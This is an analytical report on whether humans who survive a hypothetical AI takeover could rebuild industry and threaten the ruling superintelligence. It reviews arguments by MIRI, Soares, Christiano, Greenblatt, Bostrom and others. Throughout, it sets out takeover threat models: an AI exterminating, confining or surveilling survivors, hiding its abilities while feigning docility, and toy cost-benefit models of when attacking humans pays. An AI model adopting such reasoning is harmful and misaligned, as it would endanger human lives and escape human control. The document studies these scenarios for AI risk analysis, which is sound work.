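# Could a rebuilt human industry threaten a superintelligent AI that already rules?

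## What the question asks and why it matters

In a hypothetical AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, seize control of the world from people. Everyone dies in some accounts, but a takeover could also leave survivors, who might in time rebuild their farms, power stations and factories, and eventually the computer industry that produced the AI. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether they could then threaten the AI. The answer affects how the AI would treat the survivors and whether a takeover could ever be undone.

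A superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in all fields that matter for power, including science, industry and war. This is close to the definition in *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines "takeover" as misaligned AIs ending up with effectively all power, unless they bought it from humans in deals that they then largely keep. This definition doesn't require anyone to die. Holden Karnofsky uses a rougher notion of defeat in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, where AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. People could survive that kind of defeat too, in slavery or containment.

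The incumbent is the AI, or coordinated group of AIs, that holds control after a takeover. Rebuilding means that human survivors restore industry, from power and metals up to chips and AI research. Suppression is anything the incumbent does to stop them, from banning AI research to killing everyone.

An AI takeover could kill most people but leave a hundred thousand alive in a mountain region with a damaged hydroelectric dam. In the first years, the survivors would farm and repair the turbines. With electricity, they could melt scrap steel and cut new machine parts, and their children could run small chemical plants and make motors, radios and explosives. Two or three generations later, someone might purify silicon and etch a crude chip, though finding old chips in a dead data centre would save decades. Engineers with rescued textbooks could then start to train neural networks again. According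 to the argument this report examines, the ruling AI would have to step in at some point during this recovery.

### The argument in steps

1. Some humans survive the takeover.
2. If the incumbent leaves them alone, they rebuild their industry, in the end up to chips and AI research.
3. Rebuilt human industry could threaten the incumbent.
4. So the incumbent must prevent the rebuilding.

People could plausibly survive at least some kinds of AI takeover. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info, discusses a point from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise on global catastrophes. Forecasters there thought it extremely hard to kill all but 5,000 people, the tournament's threshold for extinction, because large populations already live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological strike might miss.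 The article adds that an AI might not bother to hunt such people down, "at least as long as they didn't start rebuilding human civilization". That proviso is the article's only mention of the idea that rebuilding would be dangerous to the AI, and the article does not defend it.

Rebuilding needs time, materials and enough surviving knowledge, but it does not need to be quick. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies. A ruling AI that plans for the very long run could hardly count on the mountain people never making chips, even if one might doubt that they would.

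The claim in doubt is step 3, that rebuilt industry could threaten the incumbent. MIRI's Nate Soares accepts it, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a species which has built one superintelligence could build another. Greenblatt, who puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at around 25%, sees the danger in cases where the AI has won but not yet achieved total dominance. Others think a mature superintelligence would have very little to fear from human industry. The conclusion that the incumbent must prevent rebuilding also needs a premise that the four steps leave out, namely that the risk is large enough to justify the effort of preventing it. But step 3 comes first, because without a threat there is no risk to weigh against that effort.

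The answer also matters for what kind of catastrophe a takeover would be. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that are often confused: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans may live on, even comfortably, but lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. They insist that permanence needs its own argument. Evidence that humans have lost control, or have failed to recover it by some date, does not show that they never will. If humans survived a takeover, their disempowerment might be temporary if rebuilt industry could one day unseat the AI, but would otherwise be permanent.

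The hopeful reading is weaker than it looks, because the same facts that would let humans reverse a takeover would also give the ruling AI a reason to stop them. A competent AI would see that the survivors were dangerous and act before they were ready, while harmless survivors would stay defeated even if it left them alone. Humans could therefore reverse the takeover by force only if they could threaten the AI and it failed to notice, could not stop them, or judged that stopping them was not worth the trouble.

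None of this has to change anyone's priorities today. Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements about how many people would die in a takeover should not much alter what people do now, because a takeover would disempower humanity and probably spoil much of the long-run future however many people died. That seems right about whether to prevent a takeover, but it leaves open what the world would look like afterward.

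### Two kinds of threat

Humans could attack the ruling AI directly with whatever weapons their industry can make, such as explosives against its power lines or missiles against its data centres. Or they could build a new superintelligence able to compete with it.

These threats grow in different ways. The force of a direct attack depends on what humans have produced and how many weak points the incumbent has left open. The same stock of missiles can do less harm if the incumbent moves its machinery deep underground or off the planet. A rival AI starts out on human hardware, but if it can improve itself and multiply its own factories, as the incumbent presumably once did, the size of human industry determines only where it begins. A human computing laboratory could therefore be a danger to a superintelligence even if human armies are not.

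A rival AI built by the survivors might not be on their side. MIRI describes the danger to a superintelligence as a second one "with a different set of goals", and those goals could differ from human goals too. Engineers working from rescued textbooks would have no better alignment methods than people had when they lost control to the first AI, and quite possibly worse ones. The incumbent stands to lose resources or control whatever the rival's goals are. Those goals matter much more to the survivors, who might bring down one ruler and find that they had installed another.

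The distinction also affects how much suppression the incumbent would need. An incumbent worried about missiles and explosives would have to police much of ordinary industry, including metals, fuels and fertiliser plants. One worried only about a rival AI could in principle police chips and AI research and leave people their tractors, hospitals and hydroelectric dams, though such a narrow ban might not hold if people spent centuries trying to get round it. The claim that "the incumbent must stop the rebuilding" can therefore mean anything from banning computers to wiping out humanity, depending partly on which threat the speaker has in mind.

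### The size of the gap and its direction

The capability gap is how far the incumbent's technology, industry and intelligence exceed the humans'. People who argue about rebuilding often say that the gap would be enormous or that it would be growing, as if the two claims meant the same thing.

Sienicki and Sienicki draw the distinction for an earlier stage, before any takeover. They write the gap as *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), where *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) is what AI systems can do at time *t* and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) is the capacity of developers, governments and institutions to restrain them. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since a safe margin may remain, and the gap may already be unsafe even if it isn't changing. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used for calculation.

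The same separation applies after a takeover with the roles reversed, because the incumbent now wants a safe margin over the humans. As a lower bound on what a superintelligence could be, MIRI describes a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. That comes to roughly two hundred years of thinking every week, though MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down. A mountain community with its first lathe would start far behind, but we can't infer from that how large the gap will be two centuries later. The survivors could narrow it if the incumbent stops growing or runs out of things to invent, but their progress might make no difference if the incumbent keeps growing faster than they do.

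Whether the gap between the two sides is growing or shrinking depends on how it is measured. Suppose the incumbent begins with 1,000 units of industry and doubles them every two years, while the humans begin with 1 unit and double every year. The ratio between them shrinks steadily, and the two sides are level after about twenty years. But the difference grows from 999 units to about 250,000 in year eighteen, so an observer who tracked only the difference would see the incumbent's lead growing until about two years before it vanished. These growth rates are invented, and generous to the humans. If both sides doubled at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 1,000 to 1 while the difference grew without limit.

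Neither measure directly shows how much harm the humans could do, because that also depends on the weapon and the target. The humans could fall further behind every year and still be gaining the means to do damage.

### Reasons to kill that have nothing to do with danger

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The warnings revived the popular question of why an AI would kill people at all. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, granted for the sake of argument that a superintelligence might regard humans as a threat, but asked why it would exterminate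 them when it could negotiate with them, deter them or make itself impossible to control.

That is a reasonable objection to assuming that an AI would exterminate people if they were a threat, but it does not cover an AI that kills people without regarding them as one. MIRI lists three kinds of behaviour that could end in extinction, and only one of them, competition for control, concerns what humans might do to the AI. Another is resource extraction. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for other things. The last is the spread of infrastructure. MIRI argues that if self-replicating machinery multiplies fast enough, its waste products and heat could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

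Writers differ on which of these side effects is most likely. Soares mentions an AI burning the biosphere for fuel, and freezing the Earth by enclosing the sun to collect its energy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares, finds it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably last under a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If the loss is that small, even a very faint wish to keep humans alive might save them, unless the AI is extremely impatient or several AIs are racing one another and cannot agree to slow down.

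So the strength of the human threat does not by itself determine whether humans survive. If humans turn out to be harmless, the AI loses one reason to kill them but may still have others. A strong threat may even help humans, because the AI may prefer to bargain with people who can hurt it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) first considers humans who can still impose credible sanctions on a misaligned AI, then removes their leverage in stages until they face an AI with no rivals and no long-term stake in humanity. It argues that misalignment and a vast disparity in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe.

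To keep these motives apart, we assume the incumbent is indifferent to humans, neither hating them nor valuing their lives, except when discussing views that differ on this point. Soares assumes the same. Christiano and Greenblatt both doubt that this would be true of a real AI, and think it fairly likely that one would care slightly about humans. The assumption is useful because the incumbent's response to rebuilding must then follow from what it stands to lose, not from spite or kindness.

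An indifferent incumbent that expanded across the Earth at full speed would destroy the survivors' habitat long before they had repaired the dam. The question of what their grandchildren might build therefore arises only if something gives the survivors time. The incumbent might not yet have the machines to expand quickly, or it might do most of its building away from the Earth.

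## The view that humans stay dangerous because they could build a rival AI

If the survivors do get time, the best-known reason for stopping them comes from Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues that an AI that cared nothing for humans would destroy them because living things contain energy it could use. He thinks this is explanation enough, but he adds a further reason in four sentences and a footnote, which is the danger that humans would build another superintelligence.

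Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, gives the same reason. According to the news site ForkLog, he described on the podcast *Hard Fork* a superintelligence that deliberately wipes out humans to prevent competing systems. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would probably eliminate all rivals permanently if it had an easy way to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same behaviour on a larger scale in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They warn against giving absolute power to a mind that might kill its neighbours or prevent any from coming into existence. Surviving humans would be the nearest possible source of such a neighbour.

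None of these writers relies heavily on the point. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares name two fairly central reasons for pessimism: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Neither reason involves rivals. They think the AI's expansion would kill everyone anyway, so their pessimism doesn't depend much on the rival argument. If we suppose that people have survived the expansion, the case for pessimism depends on that argument nearly entirely.

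### Harden, watch or remove

Soares concedes that humans alone might not stand a chance against a superintelligence, but he thinks they could endanger it by building another AI. He considers three ways the incumbent could respond. It could build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever AI the humans produce, watch them and shut down each attempt, or kill them. He thinks killing them is likely to be the easiest.

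Hardening against a rival AI might take a lot of resources, because the incumbent can't calculate how much protection it needs. With missiles, it could work out how large a warhead the mountain community can make and bury its machines deep enough. But a rival AI doesn't exist yet and might find methods of attack that nobody has listed. MIRI argues that humans could anticipate a hundred lines of attack from a superintelligence and still have barely begun to list them. An incumbent would do far better than humans, but its opponent might one day be about as clever as it is. The incumbent would also have to harden every new mine, cable and computer to the same standard for as long as humans survived, whereas killing them would be a finite task.

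Yudkowsky has a related worry about testing. In a discussion of MIRI's statement on the forum LessWrong, he compared AI developers to people raising a dragon in a city. They can learn only from the young dragon, and what they learn has to work the first time on one big enough to burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. He was talking about human developers, but a ruling AI that has only ever dealt with weak human projects would be in a similar position, because its defences would not be seriously tested until it could lose everything if they failed.

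Soares's footnote is about monitoring humans. The monitoring would have to reach everywhere, and catch and stop every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, while the people being watched did their best to defeat it. The mountain people might pass off a computer hall as a grain store, or split the work among villages so that no one workshop looked suspicious. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares asks. The question draws on war, where an army that bypasses a fortress has to leave soldiers behind to guard it, and those soldiers can't fight anywhere else.

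Soares argues that an AI would take humans apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. In a second footnote, he corrects this and says the AI would kill them earlier, to stop them from creating other AIs. On this account, the AI might kill people while they were still useful to it, because the risk of a rival would outweigh their usefulness.

All this assumes an AI that has no reason to avoid killing people except the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a little affection would change much. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives some examples, not predictions, of what slight care might lead to: an AI might preserve a humanity that it had edited to its own taste, separate people so that they could not kill one another, or digitise everyone's brain and keep the results in a simulated world. People in any of these futures probably could not build a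 chip factory. A rival would threaten the plans of an AI that cared slightly about people as much as those of an indifferent one. Both would therefore have a reason to stop the rebuilding, but the one that cared would have a reason to do it by confining people. Only the argument for killing people, not the argument for suppressing them, depends on the AI's indifference. Soares did consider a future in which people live on but are permanently held to a low level of technology, though he gave it a low probability and set it aside as off-topic.

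### Why a huge lead over humans is not an answer

In Soares's argument, humans could threaten the incumbent even if it were far ahead of them, because they wouldn't have to catch up with it. They would only need enough science and industry to build an AI that improves itself without their help.

Humans must have reached that level, *h*, at least once, or there would be no incumbent. The incumbent can raise *h* by interfering, for example by destroying old chips and textbooks, but its growth alone doesn't raise *h*. A furnace for purifying silicon works the same way whether the incumbent is a thousand or a billion times as capable as the humans. So the survivors could get steadily closer to *h* no matter how fast the capability gap widened.

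This argument depends on the gap between the incumbent AI and whatever the humans build. One commenter under Soares's post gave a common argument about how intelligent that rival could become. The brain of the mathematician John von Neumann ran on about 20 watts, so if machines were as efficient, a million minds of that quality would cost something like $1,000 an hour to run. They would draw 20 megawatts, which a modest hydroelectric dam can supply. The survivors' first computers would be nowhere near that efficient, and the estimate shows only that such efficiency is physically possible. Still, a rival that learned to redesign its own hardware and software could become far more intelligent than anyone would guess from looking at the valley where the survivors built it.

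But the ruling AI would have been improving too, and another commenter doubted the argument for that reason. A superintelligence is much better than humanity at building new superintelligences, the commenter argued, so it should worry about whether its own successors will share its goals. Someone replied that it is possible to have more than one problem at a time, which is true but doesn't show that a human-built AI would be a serious problem. The commenter who had raised the doubt answered that a human-built AI could be a serious problem only if the limit on superintelligence were fairly low, so that an AI could pass human level quickly but could not then get far ahead of later AIs.

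The commenter is right that the argument is incomplete. Soares shows that the incumbent's lead over humans cannot settle the matter, but not that its lead over a new AI would be small. If the incumbent has a two-hundred-year start and is still getting more capable, a rival that repeats the incumbent's first year of progress in a month remains almost two centuries behind. The rival could overtake only if it improved faster than the incumbent ever had, or if the incumbent had nearly run out of improvements to make. It might do damage without overtaking, but then we need to know what damage, and how a weaker AI would get past the defences of a stronger one.

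### What a fast rise would change

People who hold this view mostly expect AI to pass quickly from human level to superintelligence. MIRI points to the board game Go, in which AI went from never winning a match against any human professional to never losing one against the best within a year. AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing better than any human. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, because an AI that can improve itself also gets better at improving itself. Soares told Paul Christiano, who had imagined longer struggles over resources, that he expects single AIs to gain decisive advantages that keep such conflicts short.

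Such speed would help the incumbent AI first. The faster it rose, the less time humans would have had to switch it off, and the sooner it would have weapons and factories they could not match. By the time the mountain people had working turbines, it might have been secure for decades.

The same speed could also help a newcomer. Another commenter under Soares's post cited a forecasting model in which AI takes about six months to go from fully automating AI research to nearing the physical limits on minds running on ordinary supercomputers, though he did not take that part of the model very seriously. If the figure is roughly right, a human laboratory that looked only promising could produce something like a peer to the ruling AI six months later. Replicating machinery could spread just as abruptly. MIRI warns that people underestimate how few doublings separate an undetectable replicating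 machine from one that is everywhere. Starting from a single gram, such machinery would still weigh less than a tonne after nineteen doublings, but more than a billion tonnes after fifty.

These two effects oppose each other, and Soares's argument depends on the second. A quick early lead, if anything, suggests that the survivors are harmless. They could be dangerous many generations later only if a new AI could gain power before the incumbent notices and stops it.

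If the rival took six months to rise, the incumbent would have about five thousand years' worth of thinking time, at the speed of thought that MIRI takes as a minimum. Even if the rival rose as quickly as AlphaGo Zero did, the incumbent would have some eighty years' worth. It would still have to act at the speed of physical machines, but a drone in the next valley could quickly cut the power cables from a dam. A fast rise alone would therefore not save the rival. The project would also have to stay hidden while people gathered the parts and trained the first system, and then until the AI could defend itself. A fast rise would shorten only that last period.

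The argument comes back to Soares's footnote and how well the incumbent can watch for rivals. MIRI argues that even experts with direct access to an AI's internals face major obstacles in recognising it as a threat in time, and that a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. These are good reasons to doubt human overseers, but weaker reasons to doubt an incumbent AI that may once have hidden from its own makers and would know what to look for.

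If AI progress is slow, the first AI is more vulnerable at the start, but human rebuilding is less dangerous later. Critics of MIRI's statement on LessWrong complained that it relies on very fast progress, and one thought that a three-year period with near-human AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. They were discussing the first takeover, when slow progress would give human opponents longer to act against the AI. After a takeover, slow progress would also mean that rebuilders had to run a large, energy-intensive project for years while the ruling AI watched.

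### From "could" to "would"

The weakest step in the argument is from a possible rival to a likely one. Soares says that the next superintelligence humans build "could in principle be a problem", which is hard to dispute because it claims only that a problem is possible. He doesn't estimate how likely survivors would be to build such an AI, how likely it would be to do harm, or how many resources it would take to harden the infrastructure or watch the people. Christiano told him he should talk quantitatively. Soares answered that he had not thought about the question much and had meant the post to collect basic points. That is reasonable for a blog post, but it leaves the argument unfinished.

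The missing numbers matter because the argument leaves out the option of doing nothing. Let *c* be the resources the incumbent would need to kill the survivors, *g* the resources it would need to guard against a rival, *p* the probability that a rival would do serious harm if the incumbent did nothing, and *L* the resulting loss, measured in the same units. Soares argues that *c* is smaller than *g*. But killing is better for the incumbent than doing nothing only if *c* is also smaller than *p* × *L*, and he doesn't discuss *p*. Similarly, it may be cheaper to cut down an old tree than to reinforce the roof beneath it, but the owner of the house may sensibly do neither if the tree is sound. Since *L* could be enormous, *p* would not have to be large, but serious harm would have to be more than a bare possibility unless killing took practically no resources.

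Soares also leaves out an easier kind of suppression. One reader of his post suggested that the AI could destroy human technology and leave the people alive, since eight billion people without technology would not build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The reader admitted that this might be just as bad for most of them, because they depend on global supply chains to stay alive. The community in the mountains has more or less lost its technology already. The AI would only have to repeat the destruction every few generations, whenever a chip plant or a large power station appeared, and these are much easier to find than a conspiracy.

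MIRI's own policy proposals are hard to reconcile with the claim that watching humans is so difficult. MIRI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, track the relevant hardware and restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Ordinary officials would be policing billions of people, some of them very clever and very rich, and MIRI thinks the ban might have to last for generations. If officials have any chance of doing that, a superintelligence should be able to watch a hundred thousand farmers and mechanics. Soares could reply that he only said killing would be easier, and that the incumbent needs a ban that never fails, while humans need one that lasts until they know how to build AI safely. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that killing is the more convenient of two workable policies, not that the incumbent has to kill.

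The incumbent might need some of its defences against a human-built rival anyway. If it runs many copies of itself, or keeps designing successors, it needs protection against any that turn out to have different goals. Those would also be superintelligences, with much better equipment than a hydroelectric dam. An incumbent that could survive a revolt among its own successors would already have most of what it needed against a rival built by humans in the mountains. It could also test its defences on copies of itself, which Yudkowsky's dragon-keepers can't do. Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to Soares, thought that even several superintelligent police for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans fed. Soares's comparison works best for an incumbent that has no other reason to defend itself against a superintelligence.

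## The view that the danger exists only soon after a takeover

An incumbent would have to be very strong to survive a revolt among its own successors, but it might not start out that strong. In the first months after a takeover, it might have a few thousand robots and depend on data centres that humans built and could still locate. The early window is the period after a takeover in which humans could still harm or unseat the incumbent. Several writers think the incumbent would have a good reason to suppress humans during this window, and that the reason would fade as it grew.

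Paul Christiano stated this view briefly in his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that killing most humans might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict with them, especially if the AI was weak. He thought a very powerful AI would gain negligible benefit from killing them, because even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans extremely unlikely to cause serious trouble, using almost none of its resources.

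### What a weak AI cannot be sure of

Christiano argues that weak AI systems may find it hard to make sure humans are not a threat without killing them. Part of the difficulty is that an AI that has just taken over may not know where every missile submarine is, or whether some engineers have kept a few thousand chips running in a warehouse. It could search, but it has few machines and needs them elsewhere. It might therefore kill harmless people because it could not tell them apart from those with weapons and plans to resist.

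Soares made a similar point about monitoring but applied it to superintelligence in general. If Christiano is right, the problem shrinks with time, because the number of humans stays about the same while the incumbent gets more machines to watch them with.

Two commenters in the same thread also thought the danger would be temporary. One argued that a human-built rival could matter only while AIs were in transition to superintelligence and their dominance was incomplete. The other thought an AI would kill people *only* because it feared they would build another in a very narrow range of cases, since it could easily take their AI chips and leave them alive. Someone objected that an AI would very probably kill people who had already built one AI and were working on a friendly one to compete with it. The second commenter replied that a competitor would no longer be a serious threat once the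 first AI had seized all the available computing hardware.

If that is right, the danger from a rival AI ends when the incumbent holds the chips and the factories that make them, while the danger of direct attack lasts until human weapons can no longer reach anything the incumbent can't do without. The two dangers could end years apart, since an AI might capture every large data centre within a month and still have reason to worry about nuclear submarines.

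Either way, the threat comes mostly from things humans already have at the time of the takeover, rather than from anything they rebuild later. The commenter who cited the six-month forecasting model guessed that something like nanotechnology would take closer to one year than ten. On that timetable, the ruling AI could be secure before the mountain community had repaired its dam. Rebuilt industry could then threaten the AI only if it stayed vulnerable for generations or became vulnerable again.

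### Greenblatt's estimates

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the different ways people might die in an AI takeover. He argues that less powerful AIs would be likely to kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to secure a takeover without doing so. If an AI won less than full power, humans would still threaten it at least slightly, and exterminating most of them could improve its chances of staying in control.

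If an AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about 50% of people to die on average and puts the risk of extinction at 25%. Most of that 25% has nothing to do with humans being dangerous to the AI. He gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone, and perhaps a 4% chance that everyone dies because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something equivalent to them. He gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction if industrial expansion does not, which adds about 4 percentage points (5% of the remaining 85%), or roughly a sixth of the total. This last category also includes killing to win power and deaths in failed takeover attempts, so an incumbent's fear of humans it has already defeated must account for even less.

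Killing for the sake of power matters much more for the number of deaths. On the same condition, Greenblatt thinks the takeover would kill about 25% of people on average, which accounts for about 21 percentage points of his overall 50%. Extinction accounts for only 5 points of that 25%, so most of these deaths happen in futures where some people survive.

All these figures are Greenblatt's guesses, and he warns that his notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative. He has also changed his estimates a lot. In the thread under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, then edited this to about 20%. In a comment under his Redwood Research notes, he raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction to 25%. He said that much of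 this change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If anything, the increase makes fear of humans a smaller part of the total risk.

John Clark Levin, who answered Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, doubts that an AI would kill billions and let the rest live. He argues that people who expected the oceans to boil away would resist desperately, and that either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He points out that armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but people become far more vulnerable once they fail. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

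Levin is probably right that human resistance would lead a weak incumbent to kill more people, but it is less clear that the incumbent would kill everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%. Once nobody is running the missile bases and chip plants, people hiding in the mountains add little to the danger and are the hardest to find. The incumbent might become secure before it found them.

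### Who gains by attacking early

In a preventive war, one side attacks now because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. During the early window, the incumbent is usually the side getting stronger, so humans have a reason to attack quickly and the incumbent has a reason to wait.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes the humans' side of this in a bargaining model. Humans have leverage over an AI if it depends on what they supply, or if they can do damage that is large compared with what it can produce. Suppose humans could destroy a set number of factories, equal to half the incumbent's industry today. After that industry had doubled ten times, the same attack would destroy about 0.05% of it. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that this kind of leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable. It would shrink more slowly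 if the humans were also building better weapons.

Mohseni also argues, drawing on the theory of conflict, that a side gaining power can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The incumbent could offer the survivors a protected valley, and even intend to honour the offer, but the survivors would know that nothing could make it keep the deal ten years later. They might prefer to fight while they still had missiles. The incumbent could foresee that and attack first, even though it would otherwise have gained by waiting.

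*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses Totschnig's earlier version of this standoff. He expects a phase in which humanity and an emerging AI could each eliminate the other, and argues that humans should surrender pre-emptively if the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. The paper replies that, besides attacking or surrendering, humans could show the AI that they are willing to cooperate. Both proposals look worse after a hostile takeover, because the AI has already given people strong evidence about its motives.

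A reader of Greenblatt's notes thought an AI in this position would choose to kill people. The reader argued that if the AI was only a little smarter than humanity as a whole, it would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Releasing an engineered virus as soon as there were enough robots would therefore make the rest of its plan much simpler. In reply, Greenblatt pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AIs gradually take control. He argued that killing people at the end of that scenario makes almost no difference to the AIs' chances. Killing them earlier would only have added uncertainty and the risk of a stronger response, when the AIs could keep building up power instead.

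An AI might also be unable to kill everyone so early. In Scientific American, a researcher from the think tank RAND listed four things an AI would need to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to set extinction as an objective and gain control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons. It would also have to persuade people to help it and hide its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without human support. The researcher's team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four would fail. A weak incumbent might well still depend on human support, and it would then have to keep at least some of its workers alive.

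The ruling AI could therefore exterminate humans out of fear only if it learned to do without them before it became safe from them. If it became safe first, it would no longer have a defensive reason to kill them by the time it could manage without them. The period in which an AI might kill everyone out of fear could be much shorter than the early window, or might not exist.

### War between AIs

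Christiano thought that if everyone died after a takeover, the cause was more likely to be conflict among powerful AIs than their fear of humans. To win, the AIs would have to develop fast or take resources from humans. Developing a few days sooner hardly matters to AIs as a group, but it could give one of them a much larger share of everything.

Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one has a two-day head start. The one ahead will always have about 5% more machines. A sole ruler could easily give up those two days to keep the Earth habitable, but in an evenly matched war the extra machines might decide the outcome. Each AI might then destroy the human habitat, even if both would prefer a slower race.

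Such a war could prolong the early period of danger, because humans might affect the balance between the AIs long after becoming too weak to threaten either one alone. They might sabotage one side's power stations or run a chip factory for the other. Christiano considers an AI's early struggle with humans basically the same situation. In both cases, the AI is fighting an opponent of similar strength, so advantages that would otherwise be trivial become crucial.

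Competition might also protect people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence would take less from humans if they could flee to a rival, because driving them away would reduce its future income. Greenblatt makes the related point that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. But competition protects only people who can move and have something to offer. Both AIs might compete for engineers at a chip plant. The mountain community has only a damaged dam, and one AI might destroy the dam to keep it from the other.

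Greenblatt thinks that having many rogue AIs makes mass death more likely, because their situations would differ and at least one might benefit from something like a pandemic. If ten AIs each had an independent 5% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one would benefit is about 40%. The reader who had suggested the virus didn't see why the number of AIs should matter, rather than the strength of the leading one. The number would matter less if the leader could stop the others, but a leader fighting for its own survival might not be able to.

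If Soares is right that a single AI would win quickly, there would be no long war of this kind. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay about how suddenly superintelligence might arrive, somewhat supports his view. It proposes that a future kind of AI, different from today's language models, might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. One small team could then produce a superintelligence before anyone else had come close. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years. If it takes that much research, several AIs could easily reach similar strength at about the same time.

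Even several AIs might not fight for long. One commenter under Soares's post thought competing groups of AIs were plausible, but expected them to cooperate in disempowering humans and eventually to negotiate a peace. He compared them to the colonial powers, whose constant fighting with one another did not usually stop them from conquering other peoples.

A negotiated peace could break down later, though, and a single incumbent could split if its copies came to have different goals. Either event might bring the danger back. The mountain community could be harmless for a hundred years and then find itself with a working chip plant in the middle of a war between superintelligences. Each side might then have a reason to recruit the community for its industry or to destroy it. If the initial danger passes within a few years, such a conflict is the main way slow rebuilding could still threaten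 an incumbent.

### Why even a short window could be fatal

Humans would still be at risk if they could threaten a ruling AI only briefly, because it needs only one occasion to kill them. It could kill everyone in its first year even if it would have had nothing to fear from them by its twentieth.

However, the incumbent would have less reason to accept a large loss in order to kill people if the danger was about to pass. The model in Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) can be used to estimate how much less. It concerns an AI before a takeover. In each period, the AI earns one unit of reward, but humans shut it down with probability *p*. The AI can permanently remove that danger by attacking, which always succeeds but causes it a one-off loss *C*. It values each period's reward at 99% of the previous period's.

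If *p* is 1%, leaving humans alone is worth about 50 units to the AI and attacking them is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI gains by attacking if *C* is below about 49. Saklakov assumes a constant risk of shutdown, but in an early window the risk would fall. If the 1% risk instead lasts ten periods and then disappears, leaving humans alone is worth about 91 units, and the AI gains by attacking only if *C* is below about 8. A temporary threat thus justifies a much smaller sacrifice than a lasting one, but releasing a virus could still take far less than 8 periods of output.

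The mountain community would have survived the period when the incumbent had most to fear from humans. If it was still there fifty years later, its members might reasonably infer that the incumbent did not see them as a danger. They would be less able to tell whether the incumbent had decided to leave them alone or had never found them.

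## The view that a secure superintelligence has nothing to fear from human industry

If the ruling AI has found the survivors and still lets them repair their dam, it may be too strong for them to threaten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for such an AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). It would need what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

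Bostrom's takeover scenario begins with researchers building an AI that can improve itself with their help. Once it is better at AI design than they are, it improves rapidly until it is strongly superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, perhaps pretending to be docile while it gathers money, computers and human helpers. Finally it grows strong enough to act openly. Bostrom thinks this last phase might start with a "strike" that eliminates the human species and any automatic systems people have made that could intelligently oppose the AI.

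But he adds that if the AI "is sure of its invincibility to human interference", it may not target humans directly. They may die anyway, because it covers the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks.

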